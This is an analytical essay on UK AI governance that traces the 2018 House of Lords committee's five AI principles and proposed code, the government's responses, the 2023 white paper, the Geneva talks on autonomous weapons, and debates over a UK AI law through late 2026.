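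A majority is not enough under the consensus rule. The member governments met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) recounts that Russia held up proceedings on the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines.

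Governments reached the compromise at half past four on the Saturday morning. They will "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), but have not committed to making it binding. The Red Cross, which had wanted binding rules drafted within a year, regretted the result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty.

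Neither news report mentions Britain. It was not one of the seven countries that proposed negotiations, and NPR does not list it with the United States, Russia and Israel among those that had signalled reluctance to accept binding rules. The reports do not show whether British diplomats pressed for a stronger mandate, resisted one or worked for the compromise.

Britain belongs to the convention, which works by consensus, so it could have blocked both the experts' report in September and the two-year mandate in November. It blocked neither, but this supports only a limited inference, because a government can allow a description as a basis for further talks and still decline to use it at home. The ministry has drawn this distinction since 2021 by saying that it has no *operative* definition. To adopt paragraph 25 as an operative definition, Britain would have to reverse its refusal of February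 2024, and its consent in Geneva did not do that.

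## The proposed AI code and its five principles

The committee intended the AI code for banks, hospitals and software companies as much as for arms makers, but one of its principles also depends on the meaning of "autonomous". The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence offered five principles, in paragraph 417, as a starting point for whoever drafted the code:

1. People should develop AI "for the common good and benefit of humanity".
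2. AI should work on "principles of intelligibility and fairness".
3. Nobody should use AI to weaken the "data rights or privacy" of a person, family or community.
4. Every citizen has a right to an education that lets them "flourish mentally, emotionally and economically" alongside AI.
5. AI should never have the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

The committee wanted the finished code to supply the practical detail, including worked examples and checklists for designers. Other parts of its report suggest what these might have contained.

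The common-good principle is too broad to exclude much, since nearly every developer can name someone who benefits from a product. The committee came closest to a practical test when it advised research funders to insist that applicants show they had thought about how others might misuse their work. A code could require the same of companies before they launch a product.

Fairness would mostly mean checking the data that AI systems learn from. A recruitment program that learns from a firm's past hires may come to prefer men if the firm mainly hired men. The committee wanted public funding for tools to audit such data, with applications open by spring 2019. In its reply, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy acknowledged the risk and promised to work with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, but did not mention the funding.

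Much of the privacy principle was already becoming law through the GDPR, the European data protection regulation that took effect a month after the report. But the GDPR protects identifiable people, while the principle also covers families and communities. An insurer that used anonymous records to raise prices across one neighbourhood might breach the principle without identifying anybody.

The right to education fits awkwardly into a code for companies, because only a government can guarantee it. Employers can retrain staff whose jobs they automate, but they cannot make schools teach the ethics of technology, which the committee wanted on the curriculum.

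### Explaining decisions

The committee was much more specific about intelligibility. It distinguished technical transparency, which lets experts see how a system works internally, from explainability, which gives people the reasons for a decision. It thought explainability would usually be more useful to the public, but it wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems in safety-critical fields, even if these were less accurate.

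Paragraph 105 contains the strictest rule. The committee considered it unacceptable to deploy a system that could have a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. This might mean delaying the use of neural networks that could not yet do so. For example, a bank could refuse a mortgage using a simple scorecard, because staff can see which answers lowered the applicant's score, but it might have to delay using a more accurate neural network that could not explain its decisions.

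The government replied that transparency was important but that too much emphasis on it could deter development. It said transparency could be "prohibitively difficult" for deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. The health department was particularly concerned because many of the most important medical uses, including diagnosis, would rely on deep learning. It preferred partial explanations such as counterfactuals, which tell people what would have changed the result. For example, a rejected borrower might learn that the bank would have approved the loan if they had earned £3,000 more.

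The committee's rule covers both medical scans and benefit claims. The health department had a good case on scans, since doctors can check a program's diagnoses against biopsies, and a patient with a hidden tumour needs an accurate diagnosis more than an explanation. The case is weaker for a refused benefit claim, because often no later test will show whether the decision was right, and the claimant needs reasons to challenge it.

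The rule would also be harder to apply now. Chatbots can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached that answer. A regulator would have to check whether an explanation was true, as well as whether it was full and satisfactory.

### Harm and deception

The ban on harm and deception covers only "autonomous" power, and the committee did not define "autonomous" for the code.

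Under the Ministry of Defence's 2017 definition, which the committee wanted to replace, the principle would have ruled out almost no existing weapon. A ship's anti-missile gun in automatic mode, for example, counts as automated rather than autonomous, so the principle would not apply to it even if it fired at a crewed aircraft. Under the American definition, the gun is an autonomous weapon. It could still shoot down missiles, assuming that "destroy" refers only to human beings, as the grammar suggests, but the navy could not leave it in automatic mode anywhere it might fire on a crewed aircraft.

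A chatbot that bluffs at poker deceives its human opponent when it bets heavily on a bad hand. If it chooses when to bluff, it has an autonomous power to deceive, in the ordinary sense of "autonomous", and the principle forbids this without exception. A chatbot programmed to bluff on every tenth weak hand deceives its opponent just as much, but it counts as automated because it follows a preset rule. Few people would object to either program, since poker players accept bluffing.

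If a fraudster writes a false story and has a program telephone a thousand pensioners with it, the principle does not cover the deception, because a human chose the lie and the program has no autonomy. Fraud is already illegal, but the comparison suggests that autonomy is the wrong test for deception. Consent and harm matter more, and a workable code would have needed an exception for deception in games.

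### How the code would work

In paragraph 420 the committee asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to write and promote the code "with a degree of urgency". The Turing Institute and the AI Council, a new industry body, would provide input. Public and private organisations that developed or used AI could then sign up. Some sectors would have their own versions, with similar language and branding. A law firm presumed, in a note published by JD Supra, that the big technology companies would join voluntarily.

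Signatories would also have to show that they had considered setting up an ethical advisory board. This requirement is weak, because a company could consider a board, decide against it, and still comply.

The committee proposed only one means of enforcement, in paragraph 418. It thought consumers should be able to trust that someone outside a company was checking whether it kept to the principles. The Centre could do this, advise companies on how to improve and, in extreme cases, withdraw its "seal of approval". But the committee included neither this paragraph nor the five principles in its numbered recommendations, so the government could answer the proposal without discussing them. It replied only that the report highlighted some of the "high level themes" emerging in the field.

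An obvious objection to the code is that it was voluntary. Companies could decline to sign it without penalty, and a signatory that broke it risked losing a seal. The software entrepreneur Mike Lynch told the committee that voluntary measures could not work because there was no agreement on what was acceptable, and that only law and regulation would work. Timothy Lanfear of the chip company Nvidia struggled to explain how the company made sure its staff followed its ethical principles. The committee itself warned of a "meaningless box-ticking exercise", and elsewhere it called AdChoices, a voluntary scheme for online advertising, "largely ineffective".

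The committee preferred to start with a voluntary code. It opposed blanket AI regulation "at this stage", and in paragraph 386 it asked the government to look first for gaps in the rules that existing regulators applied. Companies were already writing their own codes. IBM had three principles, and Sage, which makes accounting software, had five. Kriti Sharma of Sage told the committee that such codes would not work if each firm acted alone. Some public bodies were also reluctant to share data because they did not know what was acceptable, a particular concern after the Royal Free hospital trust's deal with DeepMind. A common code could provide that guidance sooner than legislation could, and Parliament could later base a law on it.

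These are good reasons for common guidance, but they do not show that companies would follow it. Lynch's objection also applies to legislation, since Parliament would have to define acceptable conduct without agreement on what it was. But Parliament can settle a disagreement with a vote, and everyone then has to comply.

### What the government did with the proposal

In June 2018 the government neither accepted nor rejected the code. It said the Centre would "carefully prioritise and scope" its projects after a public consultation.

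The confusion the committee had described continued. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethics in public office, called on the government to clarify which principles governed AI in the public sector, according to its *AI follow up report*. In their follow-up report of December 2020, the Lords complained of a "lack of uniformity and enforceability", according to a law firm's summary, JD Supra's *UK House of Lords AI Report*.

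This time peers asked the Centre for national standards in two frameworks, one for the ethical development of AI, including problems of prejudice and bias, and the other for its use by policymakers and businesses. With a recruitment program, the first would apply to the company that trained it and the second to the employer that used it to reject candidates. This was clearer than the 2018 code, which did not distinguish between developers and users.

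In its February 2021 response, the UK Government pointed to its existing Data Ethics Framework and a guide to using AI in the public sector. Both were for public bodies, but peers had asked for standards that would cover businesses too. The government said it was still considering the Centre's future functions, among which it listed monitoring AI, working with partners and testing possible interventions, but not setting standards.

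The Centre never wrote the code. By February 2024 the Centre was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and that month the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

### The principles of 2023

The same department had published five principles of its own in March 2023, in a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

| The committee, 2018 | The white paper, 2023 | What changed |
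|---|---|---|
| Common good | No equivalent | Dropped as a principle |
| Intelligibility | Appropriate transparency and explainability | Kept, but without the rule that unexplainable systems should wait |
| Fairness | Fairness | Kept |
| Data rights and privacy | No separate principle | Left mainly to data protection law |
| Education | No equivalent | Left to skills policy |
| No autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive | Safety, security and robustness | A general aim replaced the ban, and deception disappeared |
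| No equivalent | Accountability and governance | Added |
| No equivalent | Contestability and redress | Added |

The word "appropriate" lets regulators accept the partial explanations that the health department wanted in 2018. The last row improves on the Lords' list because it covers what people can do when an AI system treats them badly. The committee said in 2018 that the public must know where to complain, but it did not make this a principle.

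Companies would have signed the Lords' code, whereas existing regulators were to apply the white paper's principles within their own sectors, at first without a legal duty to do so. The white paper's approach is closer to the committee's view of regulation in paragraph 386 than to its proposed code.

The overlap is not evidence that the Lords influenced the white paper. The government said it had built on principles that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019. Fairness and transparency also appear in many other codes of the period.

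### The London summit

The committee also wanted an international version of its principles. In paragraph 403 it asked the government to hold a summit in London by the end of 2019, where governments, companies, academics and civil society would work out a common ethical framework "on as equal a footing as possible".

The government held no such summit by the deadline. In November 2023 it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks. That summit focused on the dangers of the most capable systems, known as frontier models, and did not try to write a general ethical code.

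### AI law at the end of 2026

Britain still has no general AI law. The 2020 follow-up report did not ask for one either, because peers thought "cross-cutting regulation" could not yet deal with AI. In July 2024 a new Labour government said it would seek to pass a law covering developers of the most powerful models, but no such law had passed by December 2026.

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, went much further than the 2018 committee by calling for an AI bill and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers (UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026)). Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists lack of transparency and uncertain legal liability among the problems with existing protections. The 2018 committee had raised both problems but left them to existing regulators, new advisory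 bodies and the Law Commission.

The government's reply of 20 November stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He gave no timetable for a bill.

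Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four proposed parts: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI. Peers had asked for one in the follow-up report, but the Prime Minister's Office did not mention this.

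On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected both a frontier AI law and a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. His main reason was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, according to Constantin (2026), *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. The Labour MP Liam Byrne argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Parliament does have that power, but Reynolds worried that companies might choose not to sell in Britain.

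The 2018 committee also started from Britain's weakness relative to the United States and China. It concluded that Britain could not match their investment and should lead on ethics instead. But it conceded in paragraph 399 that Britain's decisions would be "for naught" if the rest of the world moved in a different direction. Burnham's reason for seeking international agreement first is similar.

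Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October the government proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Unlike the duty that Reynolds rejected, the clause would not require every developer to submit its models before release, but ministers could have a particular system tested.
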